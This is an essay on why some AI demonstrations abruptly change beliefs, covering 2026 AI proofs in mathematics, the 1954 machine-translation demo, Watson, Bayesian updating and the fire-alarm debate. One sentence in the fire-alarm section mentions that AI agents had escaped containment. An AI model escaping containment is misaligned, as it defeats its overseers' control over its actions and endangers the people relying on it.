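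Aaronson called it "totally untenable" to say nobody should use AI on open problems, because anyone is free to try to solve them, but he agreed that mathematicians should press the companies to behave better. Henry Wilton, writing for Proofs and Prompts, criticized OpenAI for not naming authors, submitting the papers to journals or explaining how it chose the problems. He also argued that mathematicians have built up open problems over generations to give their field goals, and that OpenAI had used up many of them in a day. That argument holds only if most of the solutions are right.

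Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal had already issued a declaration in September, a week after the Navier–Stokes result, warning of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In October seven specialists in formal proof, including Buzzard, accepted that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warned that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean could do lasting damage (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026).

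A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows that people could agree about AI's abilities and still disagree about its use. Students there planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about as many people applied to take part or judge, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The critics feared that AI companies would take credit for students' work and that the event would produce many poor papers. After Tao and Caltech professor Sergei Gukov brought them together, the two sides agreed that the teams would instead look for new proofs of old results.

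### One event or several

For Tao, Aaronson, Santens and Wu, at least, the Riemann proof confirmed a change that had already happened. Tao spoke of a crisis in July, Aaronson had conceded by mid-September, and Santens and Wu described their shock in October. Yates (2026), however, compares the proof with AlphaGo's move 37 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* and predicts that people will remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them.

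The events also addressed different doubts. The Jacobian counterexample showed that AI could settle a famous question, though perhaps only by finding a clever formula. The Navier–Stokes solution was a long proof, but it was expensive and people had contributed to it. The October results were numerous, varied and mostly cheap to produce. Someone could reasonably have changed their mind a little each time, as Aaronson remembers doing. He heard "the first rumblings" in AlphaGo's victory a decade earlier, and says they grew louder with language models and sped up over the summer.

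No good survey shows how typical he was. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, asked mathematicians for their views in October but says the questionnaire was not meant to be rigorous. The demonstrations are also harder to separate from the underlying progress than they were with ChatGPT, because each proof in 2026 was itself a new achievement, while ChatGPT packaged abilities that developers had been buying for years. Most of the shift in belief was probably a response to real improvement in the models from month to month.

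People who accepted that AI was improving quickly were still not good at predicting what it would do next. On 19 November, six weeks after the October release, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. Aaronson advised against being sure, and the proof came out the next morning. Within days he was surprised himself, when OpenAI's model settled a question from the late 1960s by proving that no method can multiply large grids of numbers faster than a certain speed. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected proving such a limit to be much easier than P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

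## Demonstrations that misled: machine translation in 1954 and Watson in 2011

Most of the demonstrations described so far left people with beliefs that proved correct, even if the dates were often wrong. Two others, both involving IBM, misled people more seriously. In January 1954, an IBM computer translated Russian sentences into English in front of officials and reporters. Newspapers announced that working translation machines might be three to five years away, but they took about half a century. In February 2011, an IBM program called Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* against two of its greatest champions. IBM then sold medical products under Watson's name that fell far short of what it had promised.

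### Sixty sentences in New York

Leon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He thought a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory, and IBM agreed to help. His colleague Paul Garvin wrote the dictionary and the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM turned them into a program.

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a printer produced English translations within seconds. Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. It had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, some of them only word endings. The team had chosen the sixty or so sentences in advance, and the dictionary contained only the words needed to translate them.

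IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), disclosed that the system had only 250 words and six rules. It also quoted Dostert calling the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might be translating in important fields of several languages, and he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote in the New York Times that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the machine could store. The reporters knew that the system was tiny but wrongly assumed that it would grow easily.

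### Vladimir and the director

One sentence reporters wrote down was "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". Its Russian verb, *yavlyayetsya*, is hard to translate because it has several meanings, including "appears", "is" and "represents". Garvin's dictionary listed only "appears" and "constitutes". To choose between them, the program checked a number that Garvin had attached to the word just before the verb.

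| English output | Word before the verb in Russian | Number | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir appears for work late in the morning | Vladimir | 241 | appears |
| Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation | law | 242 | constitutes |
| The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry | compounds | 242 | constitutes |

Suppose somebody in the audience had asked for "Vladimir is the director", which can use the same verb in Russian. Even with "director" in the dictionary, the program would have found 241 on "Vladimir" and chosen "appears". Changing the number to 242 would have produced "constitutes" and made the translation of the sentence about work wrong. The right word, "is", was not available. The correct translation of the prepared sentence therefore showed that Garvin had put a suitable number on Vladimir's name, but it gave almost no evidence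 of how the program would handle a sentence Garvin had not seen.

The oxygen sentence needed a further adjustment because its subject is "science", but the program checked only the neighbouring word. Garvin therefore attached the number to "compounds", a step Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

The program really ran, and some of its translations were less contrived than others. Most of the chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, such as "starch is produced out of potatoes", and with a larger dictionary the program could have translated many more of the same form. The sentences on general subjects relied on codes made for the demonstration. Newspapers preferred to quote these because their readers could judge them more easily, so the most famous examples were the least informative. None of the sixty sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause.

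### Public money and the ALPAC report

*Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's government-commissioned review, dates Georgetown's first grant to June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) supplied $65,000 of the $100,000. Hutchins describes CIA money as the demonstration's immediate result, but "immediate" seems too strong. Much could have influenced the decision in that time, including Dostert's friendship with the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and the first Soviet translation trials. A defence official had also said at the 1952 conference that his department would probably pay for such research. The demonstration probably helped to attract the money, but the budgets do not show an abrupt change of mind in Washington.

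Soviet officials seem to have moved faster. Dmitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, apparently saw the program in New York in early 1954. His survey of the field that October led the KGB to support translation research, which began before the end of the year. But the Soviet authorities had also just lifted Stalin-era restrictions on computing, so the research wasn't purely a response to IBM's demonstration.

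Other translation researchers were less impressed than the officials. They thought the publicity was premature and disliked learning about research from newspapers. Georgetown's own enlarged team studied the 1954 coding for a few months, then abandoned it and started again with other methods, so the government was not paying to scale up a working system.

By 1964 the agencies wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The committee estimated that the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, since much of the rest probably went to computer equipment and other research.

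ALPAC printed four machine systems' recent translations of an article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea piglets", as "the maritime piglets". In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

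The committee then listed eleven of the 1954 sentences, noted that they were more readable than the new samples, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins points out that the comparison was unfair, because the newer systems were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. The 1954 demonstration thus misled people twice, first by making translating unrestricted text look easy, and twelve years later by making the newer systems look like a step backwards, although they could attempt articles that the 1954 program could not have translated at all.

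ALPAC also had better arguments. It found no shortage of human translators. Translations from the Air Force's system, which people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 words, while contract translators charged $33. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it recommended further research on computers and language.

Only a few American institutions still had translation projects when Nelson (1967) reported on the review for *Science*. Hutchins credits ALPAC with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, but the decline had already begun. Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, and several other projects had also closed. Many people outside the field concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers found it "almost shameful" to admit an interest in it. ALPAC's report had not gone that far, and even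 quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as convinced that fully automatic translation would work some day.

### Watson's quiz win

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, and the first player to press a buzzer may respond, winning money if right and losing it if wrong. The clues are full of puns and slang, which made the quiz look like a better test of intelligence than chess. According to PBS (2011), sceptics had played down the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue by arguing that chess is essentially a mathematical problem.

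Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored the evidence for each and pressed the buzzer only if the best score was high enough. Its opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more than $3 million on the show. Over two games, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. IBM had practised against former contestants, but the company did not know the clues in advance and could not be sure of winning.

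The margin probably overstated how much better Watson was at finding answers. *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs* (Oberman, 2011) reported that Watson beat the humans to the buzzer "again and again", and champions often know an answer that somebody else gives first. Watson also wrongly named Toronto in the category "US Cities" in the last round of the first game, when it had to respond however unsure it was. It added five question marks to show its lack of confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

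About 15 million people watched Watson win in 2011, and AI experts described the win as more extraordinary than Deep Blue's, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, writes that the leading scientist behind Watson was warning colleagues at IBM to be careful.

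### Watson in the cancer hospitals

IBM worked with two leading American cancer hospitals on separate systems. Its project with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began in 2012. The system, called the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to help doctors find treatments, including clinical trials, starting with leukaemia patients. The trade magazine CIO reported that the hospital spent $62.1 million, paying almost $40 million to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. Doctors never used the system in ordinary care. The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016, when the system no longer worked with its new patient records, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

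This is Watson's most famous failure, but it isn't the best evidence about what Watson could do. The university's auditors examined contracts and purchasing and found that the project's leaders had bypassed normal procedures. A well-designed system might also have failed under such management. The auditors expressly did not judge the science, and they did not examine how much the quiz win had influenced the hospital's decision to hire IBM. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that IBM called the pilot a success and said MD Anderson could probably have taken it further.

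IBM developed the other product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals as a source of treatment advice. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation in Scientific American, found that the product's recommendations came entirely from human trainers, who laboriously told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. On television, Watson had found answers in a mass of text by itself, so hospitals that bought the product because of the quiz were paying for an ability that its treatment advice did not use.

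Watson did badly when IBM tried to make it read medical text. *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019) describes repeated trouble with patient records and journal articles, and quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saying that programs of the time were "still incredibly worse than humans" at language. One difficulty, according to Mark Kris, who led the work at Memorial Sloan Kettering, was that the detail in a study that makes a doctor change a patient's treatment may not be the study's main point (BigDATAwire, 2021).

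Watson was skilled at answering quiz clues, but this was poor evidence that it could choose cancer treatments well. A quiz clue contains everything a player needs to find one short answer, which the clue's writer already knows. A cancer patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and nobody may ever learn whether another drug would have worked better.

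By 2018 more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or reduced their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade publication MM+M. IBM's health business still brought in nearly $1 billion a year in 2021, but it made no profit, and IBM sold most of it the following year.

### Arranged shows and overextended results

The 1954 demonstration was unrepresentative because its makers had fitted the program to the sentences it would receive. A single Russian sentence they had not prepared for could have revealed the limits of Garvin's program. Watson's win was a real result, but people generalised too far from it, as many also did from the driverless vehicle races. More quiz games would only have confirmed that Watson was excellent at quizzes. Finding out whether it could help cancer patients required trying it on their cases.

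In 1961, Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left the Georgetown project to start a company, presented excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, England. The audience asked to see other Russian texts translated, but her group refused every request. Hutchins considers this perhaps the only clear case of deception in early machine translation.

Outsiders can now expose a staged demonstration much faster. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person draw and do tricks and to talk about them in real time. Within about a day, a Bloomberg columnist reported that Google had given the model still images and written prompts, then edited the result. Google had disclosed under the video that it shortened the delays and answers, but not that the spoken conversation never took place.

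### Later success by other methods

Computers did learn to translate, and AI did become useful in medicine. In both cases, people were wrong about the timing and about the particular system on show. IBM had said in 1954 that however many rules translation eventually needed, the first six would "remain basic". Instead of using those rules, the programs that finally worked well learned from millions of human-translated sentences, at first by counting which words and phrases tended to correspond and later with neural networks. About 58 years after the demonstration, CIO noted that anyone could type its sentences into Google Translate on a phone and get an English translation in about ten seconds.

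In medicine, neural networks that learned from labelled images succeeded while Watson was losing customers. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without needing a doctor to interpret them. Its makers had tested it on the task they were selling it for, in a study of 900 patients with diabetes.

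## Why some demonstrations change beliefs and others do not

Misleading demonstrations can change minds as fast as sound ones, so accuracy doesn't explain why some persuade people and others don't. Cases where few people outside a small circle reacted to similar technical news help to show what makes a demonstration persuasive. These include neural networks' wins in smaller image contests in 2011 and 2012, the limited release of GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model in December 2024.

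### The cases side by side

| Case | Surprise against earlier predictions | Could it fail in public? | Could the audience check for itself? | Human standard | Simultaneous audience | Seemed general? | Who reacted quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | Some roboticists expected years more | Yes | Could only watch | None | Spectators and press | Partly | Some roboticists |
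| ImageNet, 2012 | Far better than the trend | Yes, among specialists | Yes | None | One workshop | Disputed at first | Vision researchers |
| AlphaGo against Lee, 2016 | Early by some forecasts, on time by others | Yes | Could replay the games | A world-class player | Tens of millions | Partly | Go players, South Korean officials |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Small for users of earlier models | Yes, in users' hands | Yes | None | A million users in five days | Yes | Investors, rival companies |
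| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Large on cost | Yes, in users' hands | Yes, except the cost | None | One weekend | Yes | Investors |
| Mythos, 2026 | Ahead of a measured trend | Hardly | Only partners and testers | Skilled hackers | Officials, within two weeks | Within software security | Financial officials |
| AI proofs, 2026 | Sooner than most had said | Only through later errors | Often, by machine | Problems that had defeated experts | Mathematicians, within days | Across mathematics | Mathematicians |
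| Machine translation, 1954 | No earlier forecasts known | Hardly | No | None | Reporters and officials | Yes, wrongly | Newspapers, some officials |
| Watson, 2011 | No earlier forecasts known | Yes | No | Quiz champions | About 15 million | Yes, wrongly | Perhaps hospital managers |
| *Near miss:* image contests, 2011–12 | No earlier forecasts known | Yes, among specialists | In principle | People, in one contest | Specialists, in separate contests | No | Few |
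| *Near miss:* GPT-3, 2020 | Large for some specialists | Yes, in developers' hands | Only selected developers | None | No, access came gradually | Yes, to its users | Some specialists |
| *Near miss:* V3 paper, 2024 | Large on cost | Hardly | Yes, by arithmetic | None | No, people read it separately | Yes | Specialists |

Many of these entries are judgements, and twelve cases can't establish a rule. Dated predictions are rare for every case except Go, so most of the entries on surprise rely on trends or on what a few people said.

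Wherever people reacted quickly, many members of the relevant group learned of the event at about the same time, and the result seemed to matter beyond the task demonstrated. The group could be small. One workshop in Florence was enough to start the argument in computer vision. Each near miss lacked one of these two features. The image contests of 2011 and 2012 used small sets of pictures and looked narrow. GPT-3 seemed general to those who used it, but developers got access a few at a time. Specialists read the V3 paper when it came out, but most investors paid no attention to it for a month.

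The other features help but aren't essential. A famous human opponent made AlphaGo's win easy to understand, but ImageNet and ChatGPT had none. A neural network beat people at recognising German traffic signs in 2011, and few outside the field noticed. Mythos caused alarm although it could hardly fail in public and most of its audience couldn't test it. Surprise seems necessary but is not sufficient, since the V3 paper surprised specialists without moving the market.

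Being able to check claims about a system probably matters more for whether people's new beliefs are right than for whether their beliefs change. The audiences of 1954 and 2011 could not try the systems on their own problems. People also need to be able to check the specific claim they are drawing conclusions about. R1's users could test its answers, but the biggest mistakes were about its cost.

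### How much a result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

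Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new system can solve a wide range of problems, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The system then passes an open test, which it would pass with probability 0.8 if it had this ability and 0.05 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16, so the odds become 16 to 9. This is a probability of 16/25, or 64 percent, so the person was right to change their mind abruptly.

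If the system's maker arranges the test, the system might pass with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Because a pass is likely either way, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.19, and a pass raises the probability of the claim from 10 percent to about 12 percent. The next table applies the same rule to other situations, again starting from 10 percent.

| What the audience learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
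|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system passes an open test | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 64% |
| It fails an open test | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 2% |
| It passes an arranged show | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 12% |
| It passed at least once in 20 tries | Almost 1 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 15% |
| It passes a test that a narrow trick might also pass | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 18% |

The fourth row is about a company that tries something 20 times and shows the public one success. Even if the claim is false and each try has only a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 0.64. A viewer who doesn't know about the other 19 tries will treat the success as far stronger evidence than it is. This is why it mattered that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 mathematical problems to get its 372 successes.

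A success is stronger evidence of general AI progress when its methods carry over to other problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that the first impressive tasks a computer manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. On this view, people learned from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 mostly that a program could win at chess without methods that work on other problems. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence of general progress because its methods looked less specific to Go.

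The same reasoning may explain why, as Harry Collins told Physics Today, outsiders can be more certain than insiders. Specialists know many ways a system could produce an impressive result without having the claimed ability. Outsiders know fewer, so they underestimate how likely the result would be if the system lacked that ability, which makes their likelihood ratio too high.

People who agree about the strength of the evidence can also react very differently if they started with different beliefs. After the open test, someone who began at 50 percent should reach 94 percent, while someone who began at 1 percent should reach only 14 percent. A sceptic can therefore remain unconvinced by a strong demonstration without being stubborn.

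Bayes' rule does not explain delays, though, such as the month between the V3 paper and the fall in share prices.

### Attention and first-hand use

One reason for such delays is that people cannot respond to evidence they haven't noticed. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ChatGPT's launch as a media event that made AI tangible to a public used to abstract debates about it. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that the number of people posting about AI each week was steady until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly. But some of the new attention evidently had little to do with what the chatbot could do, since the words most typical of the later posts included "memecoins" and "binance", a cryptocurrency exchange.

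Trying a system might also change beliefs more than reading about it does. Few experiments have tested this, and most measure attitudes to AI instead of expectations about its abilities.

One of the best studies of how using AI changes people's beliefs about it is *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024). In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three reading and writing tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They told a random half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to. Users were no more worried about their jobs and were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile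 to AI.

First-hand use therefore seems to have reassured people, at least about a helpful product doing office work. Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, though 23 percent said they never used it, so the results may understate the effect on newcomers.

National opinion can move the other way. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, from early 2022 and summer 2023. Acceptance of AI making or supporting decisions fell in four of seven situations. This is compatible with the British result, because people may enjoy a chatbot and still not want a computer making important decisions about them. The Swiss surveys were also about 18 months apart, so they can't isolate ChatGPT's effect.

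Seeing what AI can do doesn't always change people's opinions of it. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), researchers told participants that AI had written the answers they had just seen. Some were amazed, but over 90 percent kept their earlier opinions about AI. How the technology is presented can also matter. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched one of three short videos about language models, or none. As the title indicates, portraying the models as companions affected which mental abilities people thought they had.

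Longer use seems to make views more detailed but not uniformly more favourable. In *Dear Diary* (2024), a randomised trial of AI coding tools in a workplace, developers liked the tools more after three weeks but did not trust them significantly more. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), about 47 people answered questions before and after working on scientific ideas with AI. They were most disappointed about effort and speed.

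Using a tool can also mislead people about how well it works. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24 percent faster. They were 19 percent slower with the tools, but afterwards they still believed they had been about 20 percent faster. Millions of people who try a chatbot can therefore make the same mistake of overestimating how much it helps them.

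Evidence about experts is especially thin. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about the risks. Learning the concepts might make experts worry, or worried experts might seek them out.

None of these studies recorded experts' forecasts before and after showing them a new capability. A developer could run such a test fairly cheaply before releasing a model by showing it to only some researchers in a group and comparing their forecasts with the others'.

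### Private doubts and public speech

A demonstration can also change what people say without changing their private opinions. Those who already held a view may voice it once others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled such choices, using riots as the main example. In this model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

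Suppose 100 researchers all privately hold an unpopular view, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must voice the view before they will. One researcher has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have spoken.

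If a researcher with a threshold of 2 replaces the one with a threshold of 1, the first researcher still speaks but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. The two groups are nearly identical, but an outsider would see a united profession in one and a lone eccentric in the other. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

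In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that is speaking at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when F(r) equals r. In the second group, 1 percent of people are speaking and only 1 percent have a threshold of 1 percent or lower, so nobody else joins in.

A widely seen demonstration can restart the process. Suppose it gives people something public to point to, so that everyone who was waiting for others to speak first now needs one fewer of them. The thresholds become 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, up to 98. The first speaker prompts two more, which makes three. The total then rises to five, then seven, until all 100 are speaking. Newspapers would report that the profession had changed its mind overnight, although everyone in it already held that view the day before.

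A simultaneous audience may matter so much because it can create common knowledge, in which everyone knows about an event, knows that the others know, and so on. A live match or a widely discussed chatbot can do this. Somebody who reads a paper alone learns about the technology, but not whether colleagues have read the paper or would take it seriously.

The model is a simplification, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter's article did not test it on real groups. In their simulations, they changed the model so that people usually follow their thresholds but occasionally act too early or hold back too long. A small amount of this randomness can lead a group to speak up when it would otherwise have stayed silent. Researchers might therefore have eventually begun to voice their doubts without any famous event.

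Confidential surveys can help show whether people have changed their beliefs or only become more willing to state them, because respondents have little reason to wait for their colleagues to speak first. Researchers' forecasts shifted by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that at least some of them had changed their beliefs.

### The fire alarm dispute

Common knowledge is also central to a dispute about whether any event will persuade people to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay starts from an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who ignored the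 smoke.

According to Yudkowsky, people in a group are afraid of looking panicky and take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because everyone then knows that leaving is acceptable. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. People could dispute any sign by saying that the task had turned out to be easier than expected, and researchers would keep thinking AGI was far off because their own work would still feel difficult. Yudkowsky therefore expected people to remain in "our present epistemic state until very near the end", and concluded that those waiting for a clear signal should start work at once.

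Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepted that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubted that fire alarms solve this problem even for fires (Grace 2021). In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people ignored an alarm but quickly obeyed a person in a vest who told them to leave.

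Grace argued that people usually become concerned about a danger gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few of them risk looking foolish by voicing concern. Scientists' worries about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering seem to have grown this way. A striking event helps by giving people something impersonal to mention, since it is easier to ask whether somebody has seen GPT-3 than to say that AI seems frightening.

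Events from 2022 to 2026 support part of each view. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the matter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun drew opposite conclusions from the language models of 2023, and security specialists disagreed about whether Mythos was a breakthrough or a marketing stunt. In September 2026 Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people promised to reconsider when AI did some particular thing, then dismissed it once AI had done it and named another. People were still arguing even though AI agents had by then escaped containment and AI had helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem, two of the warning signs that Aaronson remembers sceptics asking for.

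Yudkowsky's prediction that people's state of mind would hardly change has been less accurate. Researchers brought their forecasts forward, Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers, and central bankers spent a week discussing one AI model. Yudkowsky could reply that 2026 is "very near the end", which nobody can test yet. In the essay, he imagined that a sudden flood of research papers might unnerve sober sceptics shortly before AGI arrived, though he called that scenario implausibly specific. The mathematical papers of October 2026 came fairly close to this scenario.

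Grace's account fits these years better, but concern has grown in jumps and sometimes receded. It rose quickly after ChatGPT and again after Mythos, but in between, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI safety requirements. The response to Mythos also fits Grace's point about the person in the vest. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the American banks to a meeting, so the bankers did not have to decide for themselves whether the model was worth worrying about.

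Neither account shows that people will act in time. Grace saw hope in the gradual process, but admitted it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

### Whether the changes were really abrupt

A sceptic could argue that these belief changes only look abrupt. Historians choose the famous cases, surveys are too infrequent to record gradual change, and people looking back tend to see turning points.

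The first of these problems is the hardest to fix. Including near misses helps a little, but GPT-3 and the V3 paper are well known because something famous followed. It would be better to list every system the leading laboratories announced in a given year, whether or not it later proved important, and look for changes in belief after each one.

The objection about surveys is also strong, because a steady shift of about 11 months per calendar month between the 2022 and 2023 rounds would have produced the same two figures as a sudden jump in December 2022.

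*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or just following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 forecast of 2047 fits that range, but the habit can't explain why the same survey put the date about 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022.

Hindsight affects which evidence people remember. Yudkowsky points out that once people know how a story ended, they also know which signs they should have noticed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the Wright brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. But writers select these anecdotes too, since few people repeat a fifty-year forecast that turned out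 to be correct.

Some things are recorded often enough to show that they changed suddenly. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value in one day, and South Korea announced its AI fund two days after AlphaGo's match with Lee. But these are actions, and people whose beliefs change gradually can still act suddenly once they are convinced enough. The evidence for abrupt change is therefore stronger for attention, prices and official decisions than for experts' private beliefs.

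The clearest evidence that someone's expectations changed suddenly comes from dated statements made before and after an event, such as those Lee Sedol made before and during his 2016 match against AlphaGo.

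## What demonstrations imply for forecasting AI

Dated statements can also show whether someone was right to change their mind as much as they did. A person who expected a result and still revises their beliefs sharply when it arrives probably had the wrong beliefs beforehand. Forecasting contests and panels have collected many dated predictions about AI since 2021. Most forecasters underestimated how fast scores on hard tests would rise, but they did not make the same error about AI's effects on the economy.

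### Foreseeable revisions

Each time a stronger chatbot comes out, some people try it, are impressed and become more worried about AI. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that this pattern often reflects a mistake. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is.

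In Carlsmith's example, somebody thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 50 percent. If it isn't, they will put it at 10 percent. Their probability of catastrophe today should therefore be:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

This person can reasonably expect to become more worried, because an 80% chance of an 8-point rise balances a 20% chance of a 32-point fall (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32).

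Now suppose the same person pictures GPT-6 only vaguely and guesses that seeing it would raise their probability of catastrophe to 20 percent. The same calculation puts their estimate today at 18 percent. When the model arrives, it is as clever as they expected, but their estimate rises to 50 percent. Since the model was no surprise, the error was in the guess of 20 percent. Such a person could also lose money. Before the release, they would agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. Once it does, they think the ticket is worth $50.

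The rule also limits large increases. Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance should think it at most 10 percent likely that they will ever give it 10 percent or more, because otherwise those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future estimates above 1 percent. A sceptic with a very low estimate is therefore also making a strong prediction that they will never come to think the claim much more likely.

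Carlsmith had broken the rule too. In an earlier report, he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2070 at 65 percent and the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 5 percent. Together these implied that he would put the danger at only about 8 percent once such systems existed, but he realised he expected to be much more frightened than that.

He attributes the error to a gap between what people say they believe and what they feel. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but trying a new one still surprised him. In April 2023 he saw a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to think that our world is a simulation. Yet if asked a year earlier, he would have said such a paper was very likely to appear.

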